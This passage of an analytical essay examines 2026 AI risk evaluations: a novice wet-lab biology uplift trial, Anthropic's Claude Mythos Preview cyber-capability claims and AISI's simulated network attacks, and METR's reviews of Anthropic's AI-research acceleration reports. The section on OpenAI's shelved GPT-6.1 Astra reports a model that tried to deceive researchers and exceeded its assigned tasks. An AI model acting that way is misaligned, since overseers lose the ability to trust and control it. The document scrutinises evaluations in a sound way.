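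- The team registered its detailed analysis plan only after the trial had begun.
- It replaced the planned statistical test, which would have been unreliable because so few people succeeded.
- After the trial ended, it lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original level, because the limited material it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic.
- The companies released new models during the trial, and the team gave participants access to two of them.

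These changes are less suspicious than they would be in an ordinary study because the team settled the analysis plan, the test and the pass mark before it knew which participants had used AI. It therefore had little way of telling which group each change would favour. The original plan was also on record, so outsiders can see what changed and judge the reasons.

This protection mattered because several parties involved in the trial had a stake in it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, provided part of the funding, and staff at six AI companies helped with design and operations. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design. AI companies would have welcomed a reassuring result. Active Site hopes to run more such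 trials and could argue for them after either an alarming or a reassuring result.

### What the result excludes

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The team had planned for much higher rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed forecasters beforehand, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters had also expected AI to help more than it did.

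The published counts give an approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI, from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. This excludes the improvement of about 22 points that the trial was designed to detect, but not a doubling of the success rate from about 7% to 13%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

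There were signs of a smaller benefit. In a core task that involved growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (p = 0.025), but the team did not correct for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the result would have missed it. The OpenAI dispute raised the same issue on a larger scale, but it matters less here because the team had already committed to a different main outcome.

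The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. These steps all involved the same people, as OpenAI's five tasks did, so the 21 steps are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. After seeing the results, the team devised a further analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which is consistent with no benefit.

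These results are for beginners using models from mid-2025, and later models are stronger. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations, which found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held the participants back, the trial probably understates what a beginner could do with a current model. It is unclear by how much, because beginners still have to carry out good advice by hand, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model.

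AI has shown a clearer effect on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better on these tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The samples were small. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with one did the tasks that required programming.

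How reassuring the laboratory result is depends partly on how hard the practical work is. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, many more than the team had expected, but only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks.

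We can learn even less from the trial about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. Many participants may also have used the models poorly. For instance, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose errors. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### What a plan has to fix

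The 2026 trial had a much better plan than its predecessors, but the plan still left gaps.

| What to fix in advance | What goes wrong without it | What the 2026 trial did |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Researchers or critics choose the result they prefer | Named completion of all three core tasks |
| Smallest effect that matters | Nobody can say whether a null result is reassuring | Planned around the effect it expected |
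| Sample size | The study is too small to find a dangerous effect | Set a size, but expected far more people to succeed |
| Model version | Nobody knows which model the result describes | Allowed any leading model from three companies, including new releases |
| Stopping rule | Researchers stop when the numbers suit them | Ran to an eight-week schedule |
| Decision after each result | The company reinterprets an unwelcome result | Described no decision that depended on the result |

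The smallest effect that matters is the hardest of these to set, because it is a judgement about acceptable risk. It can also be much smaller than the effect researchers expect to find. Suppose a government would worry if AI doubled the share of successful novices from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting this would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

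That would cost more, but perhaps not four times more. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and that most of the costs of such trials are fixed. He thinks the shortage of people who can run them well is a bigger obstacle than cost.

A plan could also reverse the burden of proof. For example, a company could commit to stronger safeguards unless a trial rules out an improvement of 5 percentage points. The 2026 result would trigger those safeguards because its interval extends to 7 points. With a threshold of 15 points, the same result would clear the models.

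Under this rule, a small or careless study produces a wide interval and the company has to pay for the safeguards, whereas under the usual rule the same study finds nothing significant and the company benefits. The company would still have a reason to choose a generous limit, so someone else should choose it. In the METR post, Righetti advises companies to think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards, and to develop those safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

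### Secrecy and speed

A public plan might reveal what a test contains. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking guide because they could have helped an attacker, and a developer that knew an outside evaluator's questions could train a model to fail them. Evaluators can still publish the sample size, stopping rule and decision rule, which nobody could misuse. They can give the sensitive parts to a trusted outsider, or publish a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but changing even one letter would produce a different code, so an evaluator can later show an auditor the document and prove that it hasn't changed.

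A company could seal five plans and later open only the one that suited it, unless an outside registry counted the plans. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of sealed tasks.

A more practical objection is that AI changes too fast. METR notes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, while Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. This is a serious problem for long trials, but it's a weak argument against preregistration, because evaluators can write down the main outcome of a two-day question set in an afternoon.

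Righetti proposes running the long trials about twice a year, with several models at once, to check whether the quick tests done before each release predict what people can do in a laboratory. Companies would release models in the meantime and tighten the safeguards if a trial had worrying results. METR's post acknowledges that this works only for releases that a company can partly reverse. A company that has published a model's weights can't add safeguards to other people's copies. The proposal also assumes that a few months at higher risk would be tolerable.

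A preregistered plan could also cover models released during the trial, for example by keeping the original models for the main comparison and giving later ones to a separate group. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models and got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models.

Preregistration would not stop an evaluator from planning a weak test and carrying it out faithfully. In the earlier example, Model A's evaluators could have registered their bare prompt and still wrongly cleared the model. A useful plan must also specify how hard the evaluators will try, including the tools, the number of attempts and the training people receive before they use the model.

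## Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company that tests its own model for help with biological weapons usually hopes to find little, but in this case Anthropic publicised a danger. Sceptics saw the announcement as advertising, because describing a model as too powerful to sell also suggests that it is very good.

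### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting them. Anthropic staff published the numbers in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

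Some of the numbers concerned exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. In another test, on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 didn't take complete control of any.

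The claim of thousands of flaws rested mainly on the model's own assessments. Contractors checked 198 of its reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues projected from this sample that the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones, though they acknowledged that they could not be certain.

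Anthropic gave the model only to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet and attackers could have used the information. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes of several reports and promised to release the reports later, but a hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious.

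### The argument that alarm sells

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed in billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Anthropic had a clear commercial motive. It gave its partners and other participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay for the model. Reading that the model had found thousands of previously undiscovered flaws gave companies a good reason to want it.

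Restricted access also made the claim hard to test. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. He found it odd that so few of the reported flaws had been fixed and suspected that something was wrong with the data.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic hoped to gain from regulation. If governments believe that new models are dangerous, they may demand licences, expensive tests and heavy security, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up or a group that publishes its models for free. In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned talks with US officials and argued that America and its allies must keep their lead in AI, but it did not ask for such rules. Raising alarm is also a risky way to get favourable rules. Two months after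 the announcement, the government order against foreign users forced Anthropic to switch off two of its own models.

Sceptics cite the precedent of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 soon looked weak, and many people remember the episode as a false alarm. The comparison is tempting because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped create GPT-2 while at OpenAI.

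But OpenAI's warning was a guess about what people might do with convincing text. Anthropic claimed to have found specific flaws in specific programs, and the programs' maintainers can say whether those flaws exist. Some independent observers also took Anthropic's warning seriously from the start, including Willison (2026), who supported the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

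### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI had access to the model and no product to sell, although a government institute can have its own reasons to find danger. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also put the model inside a simulated company network and told it to take over, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

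Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Three successes against none for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview by chance about 11% of the time. The average progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

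No one defended the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. This claim is narrower than Anthropic's. It also concerns a different skill, since the test did not involve searching widely used software for unknown flaws.

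In April the model failed AISI's second simulation, which includes industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The difference between versions caused much confusion. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, explains that some early tests used a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners received. The weaker version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a rival model from OpenAI, which led some people to conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated.

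Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the scores came from the AI companies themselves, and most of the tests measured how well models exploit flaws rather than find them. Epoch AI found the evidence of a leap in finding flaws much less clear.

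### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The most direct challenge to Anthropic's claims about discovering flaws came from AISLE, a security company whose AI system competes for the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the code containing each one, and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Only one model fully worked it out, though a second came close.

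These models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a whole program and asked it to find a vulnerability, while AISLE gave its models the relevant function, often with a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledged this limitation and called the results an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a fully automatic search.

The difference matters because a model can flag every flaw by reporting one in all the code it checks. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran both versions through the models again. Six models completed three runs on each version, and reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's task to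 telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are faulty. A model that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones would produce about 6,670 warnings. Repaired code closely resembles faulty code, so the false-positive rate on ordinary functions would probably be lower. But even at 5%, somebody would have to read about 510 warnings to find the ten real flaws.

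AISLE then tried the harder task of finding flaws without hand-picked code. *System Over Model* describes a tool that uses small models to scan a whole codebase. The tool repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE already knew that flaw was there. The tool's new discoveries, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, are better evidence. They suggest that a good harness can make up for much of a small model's weakness at finding flaws. AISLE did not show that small models can build the attacks that Anthropic described, and Fort accepted that Mythos Preview probably had a real advantage there.

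Fort's conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, is also AISLE's sales pitch. He later promoted the company's product in a post called *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Readers can allow for this incentive and still use the experiment, because AISLE published its transcripts and added the embarrassing results on repaired code. The experiment weakens Anthropic's suggestion that its model was exceptional at finding flaws, but it does not cast doubt on the flaws themselves.

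### What the maintainers found

Maintainers are well placed to judge a reported flaw because they know the code and false alarms waste their time. Stenberg signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

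Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools and concluded that the hype was mainly marketing. But flaws in curl were unusually hard to find, because other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year and the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg made this point too, and acknowledged that the model might do better on other software.

Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Although the report comes from Anthropic and Mozilla was working with the company, fixes are better evidence than praise because they take work.

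Epoch AI found that published serious vulnerabilities across 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May. How much of that increase was due to the model is less clear, because Anthropic's free credits had also paid for a huge amount of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them, and nobody has published a comparison with equal budgets.

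The May update also reported a larger check of the model's severity ratings. By then outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real, but only 62.4% both real and high or critical. The ratings had looked much more accurate in April, when reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of them in a sample of 198 reports. For a random sample of that size, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two samples may have differed, since the April sample was not limited to flaws rated high or critical.

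The early figure therefore made the findings look more alarming than the later review did, as we would expect if the marketing argument were right. But Anthropic published the less flattering number itself, within seven weeks. The correction also doesn't overturn the main claim. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and if 62.4% of those ratings are correct, nearly 3,900 flaws are still that serious.

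### The attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic published a result that outsiders could check without using the model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional direction.

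For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations. Anthropic released code that runs the attack on this version, and The Hacker News (2026) put the attack's expected running time at under four hours on a large server. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK.

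HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day. They had more reason than anyone to dispute the result, so their withdrawal confirms it more strongly than an endorsement from one of Anthropic's partners would. But they did not regard the work as superhuman. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, pointed out that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week.

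Anthropic chose which results to publish, so the HAWK result shows what Mythos Preview can do when things go well, but not how often it succeeds. The company released a second result at the same time, an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. That attack is too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The blog *Cryptography Engineering* (2026) called the two results "very different in quality".

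### The model that OpenAI shelved

If companies exaggerate danger to sell products, they should be reluctant to cancel a product for being dangerous. But in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

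OpenAI based its decision on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Reuters reported that the model did not meet the company's standards in those tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. A customer might pay more for a model that finds flaws nobody else can find, but probably not for one that lies to its developers.

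The episode is evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue because of its own safety tests. It is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, because a different company made the decision and the tests measured behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities. The sacrifice may also have been fairly small, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could still sell it.

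### Which claims held up

Anthropic's claim about exploits is the best supported. AISI's results and Epoch AI's index both support a large improvement, and HAWK's designers accepted an attack that experts had missed. Mythos Preview also found serious flaws in important software, as Anthropic claimed, but how far ahead it was at finding them remains doubtful, given AISLE's results and the lack of a comparison at equal cost. Any lead was probably brief, since Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for restricted release.

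Most of the candidate flaws are still unchecked. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from all its Claude models by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic hired these firms itself, as Gujarat's factories hired their auditors. The firms' count of valid findings includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that the company lowered some totals in November after discovering that many findings were duplicates.

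Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%. Sceptics can take this to mean that most of the reports were not worth acting on. Anthropic says that maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot keep up, and that some have asked it to slow down. The fix rate would be low under either explanation, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

The hashed reports should eventually help, but the system started poorly. In June the security firm VulnCheck noticed that the showcased FreeBSD flaw was missing from the public list and that ten other findings were past Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline. The FreeBSD flaw is now on the list. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, so an outside registry would make them more convincing.

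Nobody can check whether a public release in April would have caused serious harm. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, and in August it offered a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to more security teams. If the restricted release led to no disaster, sceptics can argue that the danger was exaggerated and Anthropic can argue that the restrictions worked. There is also no forecast to score, because Anthropic did not publish how many attacks it expected from an open release.

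## METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research

Anthropic warned the public about a danger with Mythos Preview, but it spent much of 2026 reassuring people about the automation of AI research. The fear is that AI will speed up the work of building better AI until people can no longer check each new model properly. In risk reports published under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argued in February that the risk was very low, and in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR, the California nonprofit, reviewed both claims and saw material that Anthropic had not published, so its reviews make it possible to compare what the company told the public with what it had in its files.

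Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate how far its models could automate AI research. Fast progress appeals to investors, and by the autumn the company was preparing to go public. But if it could no longer confidently rule out that its models could automate research, its own rules would require fuller risk reports, and the news would help people who want governments to slow AI companies down.

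### A survey of 16 employees

In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic could not rely on its automated tests because the model already scored near the top on most of them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

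The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have ticked that box, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

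Five of the 16 participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five, however, never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

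The way Anthropic followed up matters more than the miscount. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two rated the model too high and two too low. If the company follows up only on the high answers, it corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the other two, so the model looks less capable than the staff believe it is. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

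The form's wording may have added to this. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line described employees' answers as a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could lead people to give low answers.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That mistake would lead people to overrate a model. METR also worried that employees who had spent little time with Opus 4.6 could not say what it might do with better tools, which could lead them to overrate or underrate the model.

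METR also objected to the logic of Anthropic's argument, which was only that the model could not fully automate research. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By then the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research, and METR's own tests also suggested that the risk was low. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report.

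The wide answer box, the one-sided follow-up, the framing and the miscount all made the model look safer. We would expect this from people who wanted a low answer, but people who sincerely expected one and wrote the form in a hurry could have made the same mistakes. METR's recommendations would help in both cases: neutral wording, more participants, and either a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1% or a blank space for any percentage.

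### A speed-up just under two

By August Anthropic had changed its position. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company now thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

Two is also the number in Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, sets out the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold has two conditions:

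- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

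In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

A figure just under a limit deserves scrutiny because a small, defensible choice can decide which side it falls on. Anthropic had to choose which indicator to trust, which months to use for the earlier rate and whether to round. An analyst who hopes to stay under two can try reasonable adjustments until the figure drops below it and then stop. The figure may still be honest, and one figure isn't enough to check for the kind of cluster that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

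The gap between 1.97 and 2 was also far smaller than the likely error, so the public sentence presented a close call as a no. METR's main benchmark estimate in November had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 figure was about as uncertain, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be roughly a 46% chance that the true speed-up was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not to a negligible level.

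OpenAI handled similar uncertainty differently the same month, tightening security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. Anthropic could have made its threshold harder to dispute by naming the indicator and comparison period beforehand and committing to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the confidence interval included two.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had also moved closer to METR's view in its own documents. Cotra quotes the company's share-sale filing, in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

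The delay is also a problem, because an early warning is much less useful when outsiders learn about it so late. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If capabilities were improving at twice the old speed, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR published a second, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed around 15 employees and studied test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and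 AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or another AI model can grade. It may not apply to the messier work that makes up much of research.

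The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and the result depended heavily on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
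| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

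The earlier rate matters as much as the recent one. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would be less than 1.5. METR itself raised the possibility of a slow period. This also matters for the threshold, because Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which may have been higher than the rate METR used.

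METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Brinsa reports that most of the team, but not all, supported the conclusion that progress had doubled. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), also mentions internal disagreements. An evaluator that wanted an unqualified headline could have left out these disagreements.

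### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's threshold depends on why progress accelerates as well as how fast it is. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR described its judgement as substantially uncertain, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls the 80% estimate tentative.

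If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then by a simple calculation AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not doubled the speed of its research could therefore still have been true in October. But Cotra thinks the company has crossed its threshold, because the policy requires only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic applies the policy itself, and the two readings give opposite answers from the same data.

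METR's complaint about the August report was broader than this sentence. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Some much larger numbers in circulation are estimates of individual speed, not of overall research progress. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Individual speed and research progress can differ because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and many experiments lead nowhere.

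Cotra has tried to connect the two kinds of number. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers would have to improve the methods three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power continues on its previous trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much work from researchers (3²). Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times for this step. She raises that to perhaps 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

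That is close to the staff's estimate of 12. But Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain, and agreement between a rough model and an emoji poll adds little evidence for either estimate. People at METR also disagree about such calculations. In July, Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced to argue that AI had more than doubled the total output of a researcher there, and noted that some colleagues did not accept this.

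### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR reported that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of how quickly methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

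Earlier reviews had different terms. In May, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the same power over a separate review of how its models might misbehave in high-stakes settings.

| METR's review | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic removed |
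|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| August report, misalignment | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto is in principle worse than redaction, since it can hide a whole review. But during the May review, Anthropic let METR tell people that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never been published. METR said then that it wanted to end general vetoes. By November, METR had more access and more freedom to state its conclusions, but it could show readers much less of the evidence.

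Anthropic did not redact the conclusion that its progress had doubled or the criticism of its August report. A company that used redaction mainly to protect its reputation would probably have removed those first. But redacting evidence can mislead readers even when the conclusion stays. They will trust a finding too little if the company leaves in only the weaker arguments for it, and too much if the company removes the reasons for doubt.

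METR reduced this risk by negotiating the right to say when its findings depended on something it could not show. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence therefore probably contains no decisive proof.

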